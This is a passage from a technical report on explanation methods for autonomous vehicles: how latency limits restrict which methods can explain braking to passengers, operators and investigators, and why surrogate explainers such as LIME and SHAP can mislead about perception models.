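| Level 3 driver asked to take over | At least 10 seconds from the request to the car's own fallback manoeuvre, except after a severe failure | Law: UN Regulation No. 157 |
| Remote operator | A few seconds, including network delay, and only while the answer is still valid | Design judgement, in line with the response times Waymo reports |
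| Developer | Hours or days | Design judgement |
| US federal regulator | 5 days for the report of a serious crash | Law: NHTSA's Standing General Order |
| Crash investigator | Weeks or months for the analysis, using data that California requires companies to keep for 3 years | Design judgement for the analysis, law for the data |

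## Choosing a method that meets the time limit

A spoken reason for sudden braking should reach the passenger within about two seconds. "Braking for a pedestrian" takes 1.6 seconds to say, which leaves about 0.4 seconds to find the reason and start the message. Some explanation methods take less than a millisecond and others take 20 seconds, so the time limit excludes many of them regardless of quality.

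### What each method adds to the computation

The method that needs the least computation is a template, a sentence with gaps that a program fills from the planner's variables. If the planner stored "brake" as its action and "pedestrian" as the object that required it, the program only picks the matching recorded phrase, which takes well under a millisecond. The explanation has high fidelity if the planner used those variables to choose the trajectory. But the developer has to anticipate every case, including an object that the perception model can't classify, and an end-to-end model may have no such variables to copy.

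Grad-CAM, a common way of making saliency maps, needs one backward pass for each output it explains. A forward pass turns an image into the network's outputs, while a backward pass calculates how much a small change in each internal value would alter one chosen output. Grad-CAM uses the results at a late layer of the network to score regions of the image. As a rule of thumb, a full backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so if the forward pass takes 10 ms, explaining one output would add up to 20 ms. Each detected object needs its own backward pass, so explaining 30 objects could take 0.6 seconds.

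A fast saliency map can still be wrong. *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati, 2025) cites tests in which many saliency maps stayed the same after researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random ones.

Masking methods, such as the surrogate explainers LIME and SHAP and the object-detector explainer D-RISE, hide parts of an image and record how the output changes. One explanation may need thousands of forward passes. At 10 ms each, 2,000 passes run one after another take 20 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 278 m. If the processor can handle a batch of 50 masked images in 100 ms, the total falls to 4 seconds, which is still longer than the whole braking manoeuvre. The explainer may also have to share the processor with the perception model.

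A developer can also do the slow calculation in advance. The slow explainer processes many recorded scenes, a small network learns to imitate its results, and only the small network runs in the vehicle. Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026) cut one calculation from 62.51 to 8.18 ms this way in *Learning to Explain While Planning*. But explaining 100,000 scenes at 20 seconds each would take one processor 23 days, and the developer may have to repeat the work whenever the explained model changes.

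A driving model that writes its own explanation produces it one token (a short word or part of a longer one) at a time, and each token needs another pass through the language model. *GridDriver* (Winter, Engel and colleagues, 2026) measured about 12 ms per token.

| Method | Extra computation | Example of added time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Copy stored values | Under 1 ms | Estimate |
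| Grad-CAM | One backward pass per output | Up to 20 ms | Arithmetic for a 10 ms network |
| Masking | 2,000 forward passes | 20 s | Arithmetic for a 10 ms network |
| Imitating network | One pass through a small network | 8 ms | Measurement by Ye and colleagues |
| Text from the driving model | One pass per token | 120 ms for ten tokens | Measurement by Winter and colleagues |

### Spreading a sentence over several planning cycles

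GridDriver is a research system that plans a trajectory from six camera images and a navigation instruction such as "Take a left at the T-junction". New images arrive ten times a second. The system handles each set as follows:

1. One graphics card turns the images into a map of the scene as seen from above.
2. A second card runs a language model on the map. A single pass produces the trajectory and the first token of an explanation.
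3. The language model uses the time before the next plan to add more tokens. It keeps its internal state, so it doesn't have to process the scene again.
4. When the next map is ready, the model computes a new trajectory before it continues the sentence.
5. Once the sentence is complete, the system publishes it with the time stamp of the images it describes.

Generating the sentence therefore never delays the trajectory. On an RTX 4090 graphics card, planning takes a median of 32.7 ms, and a sentence of about ten tokens takes 153 ms on average. These times don't include the pauses for new plans. In the vehicle's schedule, the sentence about a frame is finished two frames later, so it describes the scene as it was about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds earlier. At 50 km/h, the car has moved roughly 3 to 4 m by then. A developer could use the time stamp to check whether the pedestrian is still in the road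 before the car speaks.

The display shows each sentence for at least two seconds to prevent flicker, so a sentence can go out of date while the passenger is reading it. A spoken sentence can also go out of date before it ends, because each word takes 0.4 seconds to say. Cutting one word therefore saves more time than eliminating the delay in generating the whole sentence.

GridDriver predicts 18 indicators, such as yielding or following, from the same internal state it uses to predict the trajectory. These can be delivered faster than sentences because they need no text generation and can trigger recorded speech. When the car starts braking for a pedestrian, an indicator would suit the first moments better than a sentence. It shows that the internal state contained information about the pedestrian, but not that the trajectory depended on that information.

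Winter and colleagues also had an independent reviewer compare GridDriver's explanations with the camera images in 200 frames. The reviewer found 80% fully correct. In another set of recordings, GridDriver wrongly attributed slowing near a dead end at roadworks to a moving vehicle, when the surrounding cars were parked. Even an explanation that passes such a review may give the wrong reason, because the reviewer can only check that it fits the scene. Winter and colleagues warn that the explanations may not reflect the driving decisions. Because GridDriver did not steer the research vehicle, the road tests show that the computers can run it fast enough but don't show whether it drives safely.

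### Cutting the text short

A driving model that writes its reason before its trajectory needs a way to plan when the text is unfinished. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) describes LAD, a language planner that can do this. LAD takes a map and a list of objects instead of camera images, and a marker in its input triggers the trajectory. When time is short, the system puts the marker straight after the scene description, and LAD plans in a single pass. When there is more time, LAD writes some text before the marker is added.

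| Text before the trajectory | Time to trajectory | Added delay | Distance travelled during added delay at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 ms | None | None |
| Up to 10 tokens | 102 ms | 59 ms | 0.8 m |
| Up to 40 tokens | 222 ms | 179 ms | 2.5 m |

During training, Ghosh and colleagues cut the text off at random points so that LAD would learn to plan after an incomplete sentence. They saw no loss of planning performance. In the evaluation, they fixed the number of tokens in advance, so they have not shown what happens when a safety monitor interrupts LAD without warning.

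GridDriver's sentence doesn't delay the trajectory, but every token that LAD writes does. In Weng and Yun's simulator experiment, a different end-to-end model drove much worse once its commands were about 150 ms late. LAD may tolerate more or less delay than that model, but 40 tokens would be hard to justify while the car is moving. When a pedestrian steps out, LAD should plan without text and leave the explanation to a later cycle.

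LAD saves tokens by filling a fixed sentence with a type of scenario and an action. It might report that the car is waiting for a pedestrian to cross and is stationary. The sentence describes the scene and the car's status without claiming that the pedestrian caused the stop, although most passengers would assume it did.

Longer explanations take much more time to generate. In *VLAD*, Gariboldi, Tokida and colleagues (2025) used a language model with 7 billion parameters to choose a command, such as "turn left", for a separate end-to-end planner and to explain the choice. A short justification took 0.88 seconds. A long one, which also described the surroundings and the road users that called for caution, took 3.41 seconds. Storing the parameters at lower precision reduced these times only to 0.82 and 3.33 seconds.

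Gariboldi and colleagues consider the short format fast enough for explanations, though perhaps not for generating the commands. It would suit a passenger who can wait a second for an answer. For sudden braking, it would take twice the 0.4 seconds available, and the long format would be ready only as the car stopped.

### Estimating the pressure of six driving rules

Ye and colleagues worked with a diffusion planner, which refines random values step by step into a trajectory. They trained it to respect six rules: avoid collisions, stay in the lane, obey the speed limit, stay within the vehicle's physical limits, drive comfortably and make progress along the route. They defined a "pressure" for each rule, which measures how strongly that rule would alter the planned trajectory.

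The calculation starts with a cost *J* that measures how badly the trajectory breaks the rule. The cost is close to zero when the trajectory obeys the rule and grows roughly with the square of the violation. A backward pass then finds the gradient, which shows how much the cost would change if each number in the trajectory changed slightly. For a trajectory of *D* numbers, the raw pressure *g* is:

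*g* = √(sum of the squared gradient values / *D*)

The six rules use different units, so Ye and colleagues divide *g* by a typical value *κ* for that rule. A logarithm keeps rare extreme values from dominating:

pressure = log(1 + *g* / *κ*)

The speed rule is the simplest example. Its penalty is roughly the square of the excess speed in metres per second, so it rises at a rate of 2 per extra m/s when the vehicle is 1 m/s over the limit, and at a rate of 6 when it is 3 m/s over. Below the limit the rate is practically zero, so the rule has almost no effect on a trajectory that obeys it.

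The exact calculation repeats the backward pass for each rule. To avoid that delay, Ye and colleagues froze the planner and stored the exact pressures for 100,000 samples. They then trained a small network, called an attribution head, to predict those pressures from the planner's internal state, the trajectory and the scene. On an RTX 4080 graphics card with stored planner states, the head took 8.18 ms, compared with 62.51 ms for the exact calculation.

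### Why rule pressure is not the reason for a plan

The head and the exact calculation agreed on the rule with the highest pressure in about 71% of frames. Even perfect agreement would not make the explanation faithful to the planner, because a rule's gradient shows how the trajectory would have to change to satisfy the rule better, not what produced the trajectory. The rules influenced the planner's training, but the planner does not calculate them while driving.

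The braking example shows how much this matters. In the collision rule used by Ye and colleagues, the required gap in metres depends on *c*, the speed in metres per second at which the car is approaching the other road user:

required gap = 0.5 + 0.8*c* + *c*² / 8

Suppose the pedestrian stays in the lane and the car brakes from 50 km/h at 4 m/s², once with the pedestrian 30 m ahead and once with them 40 m ahead.

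| | Pedestrian 30 m ahead | Pedestrian 40 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Where the car stops | 6 m short | 16 m short |
| Speed when the gap is 20 m | 10.6 m/s | 5.7 m/s |
| Gap the rule requires at that speed | 23.1 m | 9.2 m |
| Collision pressure | Above zero | Close to zero |

The car brakes for the pedestrian in both cases, but the collision pressure shows this only when the pedestrian is 30 m ahead. At 40 m, the planned braking satisfies the collision rule throughout, so there is nothing left to correct. The highest pressure might then come from the progress rule, because a car that stops falls behind on its route. A display that gave the rule with the highest pressure as the reason for stopping could wrongly tell the passenger that the car stopped to make progress.

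A better test would be to delete the pedestrian and rerun the planner. If the car then kept its speed in both cases, the pedestrian caused the braking in both. Ye and colleagues leave such tests to future work.

They tested instead whether the pressures rose before trouble in simulated drives, such as a collision or a car leaving its lane. The correlation between the head's pressures and later risk averaged about 0.2 across seven measures of risk. When they shuffled the pressures in time, the correlation fell almost to zero on the test set for which they report this comparison. The pressures therefore give a weak warning of risk. A developer could use them to find plans with little margin for error, but should label the result "little clearance" rather than "braking to avoid a collision".

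### How latency figures mislead

A low average latency can hide occasional long waits. *DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that trains a driving model in simulation using two vision-language models. A fast model processes every frame, while a slow one runs only when the scene differs enough from recent ones. The slow model writes new descriptions of danger and safe driving, which help set the driving model's rewards. Wasif and colleagues say that running the slow model this way has a negligible effect on overall latency.

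Suppose a vehicle used the same arrangement to explain its driving, with an ordinary step taking 9 ms and a call to the slow model adding 3 seconds once every 100 steps. The average would be 39 ms per step, but a passenger waiting for the slow model's explanation would wait 3 seconds, probably just after something unexpected had happened, because a changed scene triggers the call. The average also depends on the route. Wasif and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed threshold may trigger too many calls in cluttered surroundings. With a call every 20 steps, the average would rise to 159 ms.

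Some reported times cover only part of the system. GridDriver's 32.7 ms would allow about 30 plans a second, but the complete system in the vehicle produced 9.4, mostly because new images arrive only ten times a second. Winter and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to moving, preparing and synchronising the sensor data, and to scheduling. LAD's times start from a finished list of objects, so they leave out perception. The 8.18 ms for the rule-pressure head doesn't include the diffusion planner, which takes about 250 ms a step.

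Adding the exact pressure calculation to the running planner raised the time per step from 251 to 465 ms. That 214 ms increase is more than three times the 62.51 ms that Ye and colleagues measured on stored states, so a designer who had planned for the smaller figure would have missed the time limit.

Hardware matters as much. The timings for GridDriver, LAD and the rule-pressure head all come from desktop or workstation graphics cards, and GridDriver's research vehicle carries two of them. Gariboldi and colleagues do not name the hardware they used to time VLAD. The comparison in *RAD-LAD* includes one result from a computer made for vehicles, NVIDIA's Orin, on which the earlier system DriveVLM took 410 ms.

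The term "real-time" means little without a latency measurement. Patapati and colleagues describe XYZ-Drive, a driving model that also writes explanations, as real-time but report no latency. The model has 11 billion parameters, which occupy about 22 GB at two bytes each. A language model has to read nearly all of its parameters from memory for each token it writes. On a graphics card that reads 1,000 GB a second, this alone would take about 22 ms per token, or 220 ms for a ten-token explanation, which is more than twice the roughly 100 ms that Patapati and colleagues give a vehicle to react.

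A team choosing a method should ask for the worst-case delay, measured on the computer that will go into the vehicle while perception and planning are running at full load. If the supplier can give only a percentile, the team should convert it into the number of late explanations per hour. At ten explanations a second, a method that is on time in 99.9% of cases is late 36 times an hour.

The team should also consider how much time passes between the sensor reading and the moment the person sees or hears the explanation. A GridDriver sentence completed 0.3 seconds after the reading would be more than 3 seconds old by the end of an eight-word announcement. If the pedestrian could have left the road by then, the car needs a shorter message or a final check before the announcement.

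### A decision procedure by audience

The choice can follow the same steps for every audience:

1. Start with the audience's time limit and subtract the time needed for detection, delivery and understanding. The remainder is the time available for generation.
2. Look for a variable that answers the person's question and that the planner used in its decision. If there is one, use a template.
3. If there is no such variable, keep only the methods whose worst-case delay fits the remaining time on the vehicle's own computer.
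4. If no method fits, give a status message at once and the explanation later.
5. Measure the fidelity of the chosen method before passengers, drivers or operators rely on it.

For passengers, drivers and other road users, delivery and understanding leave little time for generation. The starting points below are design judgements:

| Audience and situation | Time for generation | Start with | Avoid |
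|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger, sudden braking | Less than 0.4 s | Icon or recorded phrase chosen from the planner's variables | Long text, masking |
| Passenger who asks a question | 1 to 2 s | Template, or a short generated answer that has passed fidelity tests | Text that takes 3 s to write |
| Pedestrian or cyclist | Almost none | Status signal based on the planned trajectory | Generated reasons |
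| Level 3 driver asked to take over | Almost none | Recorded request, then a short template | Any text that delays the request |
| Remote operator | About 1 s | Detected objects, uncertainty and proposed plan, all already computed | Masking |
| Developer | Hours | Masking, exact gradients, deleting objects and running the software again | A fast imitation when the exact calculation is affordable |
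| Regulator or crash investigator | Days to months | Replay of the stored inputs, then the developer's methods | New text presented as the original reason |

If an end-to-end model has no variable that can fill in the passenger's message, an indicator like GridDriver's can be used instead, once tests show that the trajectory depends on the same information as the indicator. Until then, the car should announce only "Braking", without a reason.

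## Using surrogate explainers on perception models, and where they fail

A developer with hours to spare can use LIME and SHAP, the best-known surrogate explainers, to score how much each part of a camera image contributed to the perception model's output. The scores are easy to read but can be badly wrong about a partly hidden pedestrian, because a simple model can match the perception model on most images and still miss the combination of image parts that matters.

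### How LIME explains one camera image

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which explains one output at a time. It needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so the same program works on any network.

Suppose a developer wants to know why the detector, the part of the perception model that finds objects, reported a pedestrian beside the van. The developer first picks one number to explain, such as the detector's pedestrian score, from 0 to 1, at that place in the image. LIME then takes five steps:

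1. It divides the image into regions of similar neighbouring pixels. One region might cover the pedestrian's jacket and another a stretch of road.
2. It makes new images by hiding random subsets of the regions, usually under grey or the region's average colour.
3. It runs the detector on every new image and records the score.
4. It gives each new image a weight. An image with few hidden regions is closer to the original and gets a larger weight.
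5. It fits a linear model that predicts the detector's score from which regions are visible. The coefficient of each region becomes its score in the explanation.

The fit looks for the simple model *g* that minimises:

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*)

Here *f*(*z*) is the detector's score for the altered image *z*, *g*(*z*) is the linear model's prediction and Ω(*g*) is a penalty that keeps the explanation short. The weight π(*z*) falls with the distance *D* between the altered image and the original:

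π(*z*) = exp(−*D*² / σ²)

The width σ sets how quickly it falls. To measure how well the linear model fits, a developer can calculate the weighted R-squared, in which *m* is the weighted average of the detector's scores:

R² = 1 − Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² / Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *m*)²

An R² of 1 means the linear model reproduces every score, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting the average. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend showing users an estimate of fit alongside the explanation. In 2016 they needed about ten minutes to explain one output of Inception, a large image network.

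### A half-hidden pedestrian

An invented example with only two regions, the pedestrian's torso and legs, shows what a good-looking fit can conceal. The detector scores 0.9 when both are visible, 0.2 when either is visible alone and 0.1 when neither is. It reports a pedestrian if the score is at least 0.3. A linear fit that weights the four images equally starts at −0.05 and adds 0.40 for each visible region:

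| Visible | Detector's score | Linear prediction | Detector reports a pedestrian? | Linear model predicts a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torso and legs | 0.9 | 0.75 | Yes | Yes |
| Torso only | 0.2 | 0.35 | No | Yes |
| Legs only | 0.2 | 0.35 | No | Yes |
| Neither | 0.1 | −0.05 | No | No |

The linear model's R-squared is 0.78, which many developers would accept. But an engineer who relied on the model would conclude that the vehicle detects a person whose legs are behind a parked car's bonnet, when it misses that person.

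The error arises because LIME adds a fixed amount for each region. The legs raise the detector's score by 0.1 in an empty scene but by 0.7 once the torso is visible, and LIME's coefficient of 0.40 is the average of the two. Running LIME for longer would not help, because the fit already uses every possible combination of regions.

Weighting images by their closeness to the original moves the error to those with little weight. Suppose the complete pedestrian has a weight of 1, each half-hidden one 0.5 and the empty scene almost none. Without a penalty, the linear model would match the first three scores almost exactly, and R-squared would be close to 1. For the empty scene, however, it would predict −0.5 instead of 0.1. A high weighted R-squared is therefore evidence of a good fit only for images with substantial weight. In a real image with dozens of regions, hiding a pedestrian's legs may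 mean hiding several regions, which puts the half-hidden pedestrian further from the original and reduces its weight.

The developer's choice of regions matters just as much. If one region covered the whole pedestrian, the detector's score would be 0.9 with that region and 0.1 without it. A straight line fits two points perfectly, so R-squared would be 1, but the explanation would contain nothing about half-hidden people.

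Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even for images close to the one being explained. They also note that explanations built from image regions can't express some causes. For example, a model that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to the tone of the entire picture. A detector that fails at dusk would pose the same problem, because no single region contains the darkness.

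### How SHAP shares out the score

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which takes its scores from game theory. The Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could join. In an image, the regions are the players and the detector's score is the payoff. With *M* regions, the value of region *i* is:

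φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of the other regions, and |*S*| is the number of regions in it. In the example, the torso adds 0.1 if it appears first and 0.7 if it appears after the legs, so its value is the average, 0.4. The legs also get 0.4. These two values and the empty scene's 0.1 add up to 0.9, the detector's score for the complete pedestrian.

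Lundberg and Lee call this exact sum "local accuracy". They prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores that have this property and two others: a missing region gets a value of zero, and a region's value does not fall if the model changes so that the region contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

The proof makes SHAP more principled than LIME, but it doesn't prevent a misreading in the half-hidden pedestrian example. An engineer might read the legs' 0.4 as the amount the score would drop without them and expect a score of 0.5. The score actually drops by 0.7, to 0.2. On this image, SHAP would mislead the engineer more than the equally weighted LIME fit, which predicted 0.35.

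SHAP is also slow, because each extra region doubles the number of combinations. Ten regions need 1,024 detector runs and 20 need more than a million, or almost three hours at 10 ms each. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes the exact calculation as NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast for every large case.

Lundberg and Lee therefore also offer Kernel SHAP, which, like LIME, fits a linear model to a sample of combinations of hidden and visible regions. It weights the combinations so that the model's coefficients estimate Shapley values. With 20 regions, an image with one hidden region has a weight of 0.05, while an image with ten hidden regions has a weight of about 0.000001. To simplify the calculation, the method can assume that the regions vary independently. In street scenes they don't, since a torso rarely appears without legs unless something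 hides them.

### When an average hides the rare cases

A developer may want a surrogate for many frames at once, such as a small decision tree fitted to the detector's output over a whole drive. The usual measure of fidelity is then the share of frames on which the two agree. Suppose the detector reports a pedestrian in 20 of 1,000 frames:

| Frames | Surrogate agrees on | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
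| Without a pedestrian | 970 of 980 | 99% |
| With a pedestrian | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| All | 970 of 1,000 | 97% |

The surrogate scores 97% despite failing on every frame that could explain braking for a person. A surrogate that never reported a pedestrian would score 98%.

Reporting the two groups separately exposes the failure, but 20 frames are too few to show that a surrogate reliably matches the detector. A surrogate that disagreed with the detector on 14% of pedestrian frames would have about a 1 in 20 chance of matching all 20. Frames from one drive may also show the same person several times, which weakens the evidence further. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) warns that one false negative may be too many in a high-stakes decision. A developer should therefore deliberately collect frames of half-hidden, distant and poorly lit pedestrians and report the agreement for each kind.

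### Different answers for the same image

LIME hides regions at random, so two runs on the same image can produce different scores. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, measured this on 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They explained each photograph ten times with different random seeds and compared the lists of the 20 highest-scoring regions using the Jaccard index, which is the number of regions on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

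At LIME's default width of 0.25, the index was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 altered images per run, so two runs shared only about 11 of their top 20 regions. R-squared was close to zero because the fitted model predicted almost the same score whatever LIME hid. A developer who ran LIME once would see a definite ranking and no sign of the problem.

Tan and colleagues attribute the instability to the weights. Under the weighting formula, hiding one region reduces an image's weight to about a ten-millionth. Random sampling hides about half of the regions, and an image with ten of its 20 regions hidden has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. The altered images have practically no influence on the fit, so the penalty pushes every coefficient towards zero and tiny random differences determine the ranking.

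How far this fault affects other versions of LIME depends on how they measure distance. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) uses cosine distance, which depends on the proportion of regions still visible. With its formula and the same kernel width, an image with half its regions hidden keeps a weight of about 0.5. A team should therefore check the formula in its own software before assuming that it needs the fix.

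Random sampling is hard to avoid altogether, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also found that fitting LIME explanations involves uncertainty that users should not ignore. *On Evaluating Black-Box Explainable AI Methods for Enhancing Anomaly Detection* (Nazat, Arreche and Abdallah, 2024) compared SHAP and LIME on models that detect abnormal vehicle behaviour from messages and sensor readings. SHAP's explanations were more stable, while LIME was faster in most cases. Neither produced a valid explanation for every sample. The models used tables of named measurements, so the ranking may differ for camera images, where someone also has to choose the regions.

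Changing the perception model can change the explanation even if accuracy stays the same. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained several kinds of image network to predict how authentic people would judge AI-generated pictures to be. They explained the predictions with LIME, Grad-CAM and pixel masking. The explanation maps from different kinds of network generally agreed only weakly, even when the networks predicted the ratings equally well. The maps may still be accurate, since two networks can reach the same answer from different parts of a picture. When a vehicle's perception model is replaced, explanations of the old model are therefore poor evidence about the new one.

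### Painted regions and awkward boundaries

LIME's altered images don't resemble what a car's camera would record. An image of a street might have one grey patch over a van's door and another over half of a pedestrian. The detector wasn't trained on such images, so its score may reflect the patches themselves as well as the content they hide.

*A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (Rahnama and Boström, 2019) compared LIME's altered images with training images. In all 188 ImageNet cases, a statistical test found that the two sets differed, and that the network's outputs for them differed too. LIME's linear models had low fidelity. But the experiment overstates the case against hiding patches of an image, because it compared versions of one photograph with randomly chosen photographs of the same class. The test would probably have found a difference even if no patches had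 been hidden.

A single image in Sokol and Flach's paper isolates the effect of the paint. An image network gave a photograph of a dog an 83% probability of being an Eskimo dog. They hid every region except the one with the highest LIME score, using two kinds of paint:

| How they hid the other ten regions | Probability of "Eskimo dog" |
|---|---|
| Each region's average colour | 77% |
| Black | 9% |

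The visible region was the same in both pictures, so the difference must come from the colours used to fill the hidden regions. Filling each hidden region with its average colour preserves the edges between regions and hardly changes those that were already nearly uniform, so the network could apparently still recognise much of the dog. Changing the fill colours also swapped the two most important regions in LIME's ranking.

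The same failure could occur with a driving image. If LIME hides a pedestrian's dark trousers by filling them with their average colour, a dark, leg-shaped patch may remain against a pale van. If the detector still finds the legs, LIME will give them a low score even though the detector depends on them.

The same photograph also confirms that the effects of regions don't add up in a real network. The two highest-scoring regions had LIME scores of about 0.4 and 0.3, but with the first one visible, revealing the second raised the probability only from 77% to 81%. The first region alone was nearly enough, whereas the invented detector needed both regions, and a linear model has trouble with either pattern.

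Region boundaries usually follow colour and texture, so they may not match the objects. If one region includes the pedestrian's shoes and the van's tyre, a reader can't tell from its score which one mattered. Smaller regions separate the two, but each is more uniform, so painting it with its average colour changes it less. Sokol and Flach base this argument on how images work and did not measure how often different boundaries change an explanation.

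### What the remedies leave unsolved

| Remedy | What it improves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the random seed | Another engineer gets the same result | A different seed may give a different ranking |
| Use more altered images | Less random variation | The linear model still gets the half-hidden pedestrian wrong |
| GLIME | Stable rankings from fewer images | The model is still linear, and the developer must choose a suitable width |
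| Draw regions around objects | Separate scores for pedestrian and van | The choice of paint still affects the result |
| Fit a tree instead of a linear model | Regions can matter in combination | The tree still describes painted images |

Sokol and Flach say that a fixed seed gives only "an illusion of stability". A fixed seed is still worth using because it lets a colleague repeat the analysis, but the developer should also try about ten other seeds and report how much the ranking changes.

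GLIME, Tan and colleagues' replacement for LIME, samples most of its altered images close to the original, whereas LIME samples them widely and gives most of them tiny weights. Two versions, GLIME-Binomial and GLIME-Gauss, gave stable rankings with only 200 to 400 altered images. GLIME-Binomial still hides regions of the image, while GLIME-Gauss adds a little random noise instead, so it needs no fill colour for hidden regions.

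Stability alone can be misleading. By the published formula, GLIME-Binomial keeps each region with a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²)). At a width (σ) of 0.25, it would hide a given region in about one of every nine million images. A run of 400 images with 40 regions each would have less than a 1 in 500 chance of hiding anything, and runs that hide nothing will agree. At a width of 1, it would hide about 27% of the regions. A developer should count the hidden regions before taking a stable ranking as a good sign. GLIME-Gauss avoids this problem, but it measures the effect of slight noise, which can't show what the detector would do if a bin covered the pedestrian's legs.

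Tan and colleagues also asked people to rate the explanations, with ten participants in each of two tests. When the network was right, participants scored GLIME 3.37 out of 5 for matching their intuition and LIME 2.96. When it was wrong, they scored GLIME 3.42 for helping them understand the error and LIME 2.33. These ratings measure plausibility. The experiments used ordinary photographs and image classifiers, so GLIME's performance on a driving detector is still unknown.

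LIMEtree, Sokol and Flach's own remedy, fits a decision tree. In the two-region example, a tree with four leaves can reproduce all four of the detector's scores, including 0.2 for a half-hidden pedestrian. Sokol and Flach also replace the tree's prediction at each leaf with the network's actual output for one representative image, so explanations read from the tree are exactly right for those images. This guarantee depends on a fixed method of hiding regions and doesn't extend to a person standing behind a real bin. A tree covering every combination of 20 regions would need over a million leaves, too many for anyone to read.

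*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 40 LIME variants and groups them by the problems they target, which are locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency. Some variants use modern segmentation models to draw regions that make more sense to people. But about half have no public code, and many papers compare their method only with the original LIME, so a developer has little basis for choosing one for a pedestrian detector.

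Rahnama and Boström suggest using real training images close to the one under study instead of altered ones. For the pedestrian, a developer could collect recorded frames in which bins, bonnets and van doors hide people's legs, and see whether the detector finds them. This tests the prediction that the two-region surrogate got wrong. The developer would need enough such frames, and they will differ in lighting, distance and clothing as well as in what is hidden.

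Even with these remedies, anyone relying on an explanation still has to trust the model's supplier, because a developer can build a model for which explainers such as LIME and SHAP give misleading results.

### A LIME–SHAP hybrid for vehicles

Tahir, Alayed and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Hybrid XAI Solution for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to make the two explainers fast enough to run in a car. Their method scores every feature with LIME, calculates SHAP values only for the *k* features that LIME ranks highest, and mixes the two:

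hybrid score = α × LIME score + (1 − α) × SHAP value

The remaining features keep their LIME scores. This saves time, but SHAP can't correct LIME's most serious mistake, ranking an important region too low. The mixed scores also aren't guaranteed to add up to the model's output, as SHAP scores are.

Tahir and colleagues tested the method with three networks on KITTI, a set of recorded street scenes, and ran it on a Jetson Nano, a small and inexpensive NVIDIA computer. These are the headline results, with the distance a car covers at 50 km/h in the same time:

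| Network | Reported fidelity, LIME | Reported fidelity, hybrid | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.28 s | 3.9 m |
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.571 s | 7.9 m |
| SegNet | 0.84 | 0.88 | 3.889 s | 54 m |

The paper gives formulas for overlap, accuracy, precision, recall, running time and memory, but describes fidelity only in words, as the accuracy of the explanations and their alignment with the model's decisions. The 0.90 could be an R-squared, a rate of agreement or something else. A rate of agreement could be that high despite a complete failure on pedestrians, as in the 1,000 frames above. Without a formula for fidelity, the improvement over LIME is also impossible to interpret.

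Only the ResNet-18 time, 0.28 seconds, would fit into the 0.4 seconds available for explaining sudden braking to a passenger. The times are also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give α, *k* or the number of altered images. At 10 ms per detector run, 0.28 seconds would allow only 28 runs. The results table also lists 0.58 seconds for ResNet-50 and 3.92 seconds for SegNet, both slightly longer than the times in the abstract.

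The hybrid should take longer than LIME alone, since the paper's algorithm runs LIME on every feature and then adds SHAP. But the paper's formula for total time subtracts LIME's time for the features that SHAP examines, even though LIME has already run on them. The reported times for SegNet are 3.92 seconds for the hybrid and 4.0 seconds for LIME alone.

One of the test explanations marks a vehicle's shadow and the edges of the road as important for detecting the vehicle. This could be useful to know, because a detector that relies on shadows might miss vehicles at night or under cloud. It could also be an artifact of how LIME chose and painted the regions. Without a defined measure of fidelity, a developer has to change the shadow and run the detector again to find out which is true.

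The framework also adds the explanation scores to the policy that selects the car's next action, so wrong scores could change how the car drives as well as confuse people. A company adopting the method should leave the scores out of the policy until it has measured the explainer's fidelity on the cases that matter for safety.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should stop using such explainers and build models that people can read directly. She reasons that an explanation with perfect fidelity would be equivalent to the original model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If an explainer agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and the user can't tell which ones.

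Her deeper objection is that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different information. In her example, a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again may use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, a surrogate based on race could imitate the model well and still give a false account of how it works. A surrogate for a pedestrian detector might likewise rely on zebra crossings, since many pedestrians appear there. It would agree with the detector on most frames but be useless when someone steps out from behind a van where there is no crossing.

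Rudin also rejects the usual defence that opaque models are more accurate. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped her team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm could.

That evidence comes mainly from tables with meaningful columns, such as age or the number of past offences. A camera image has millions of pixel values with no such meaning. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but she argues that developers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy.

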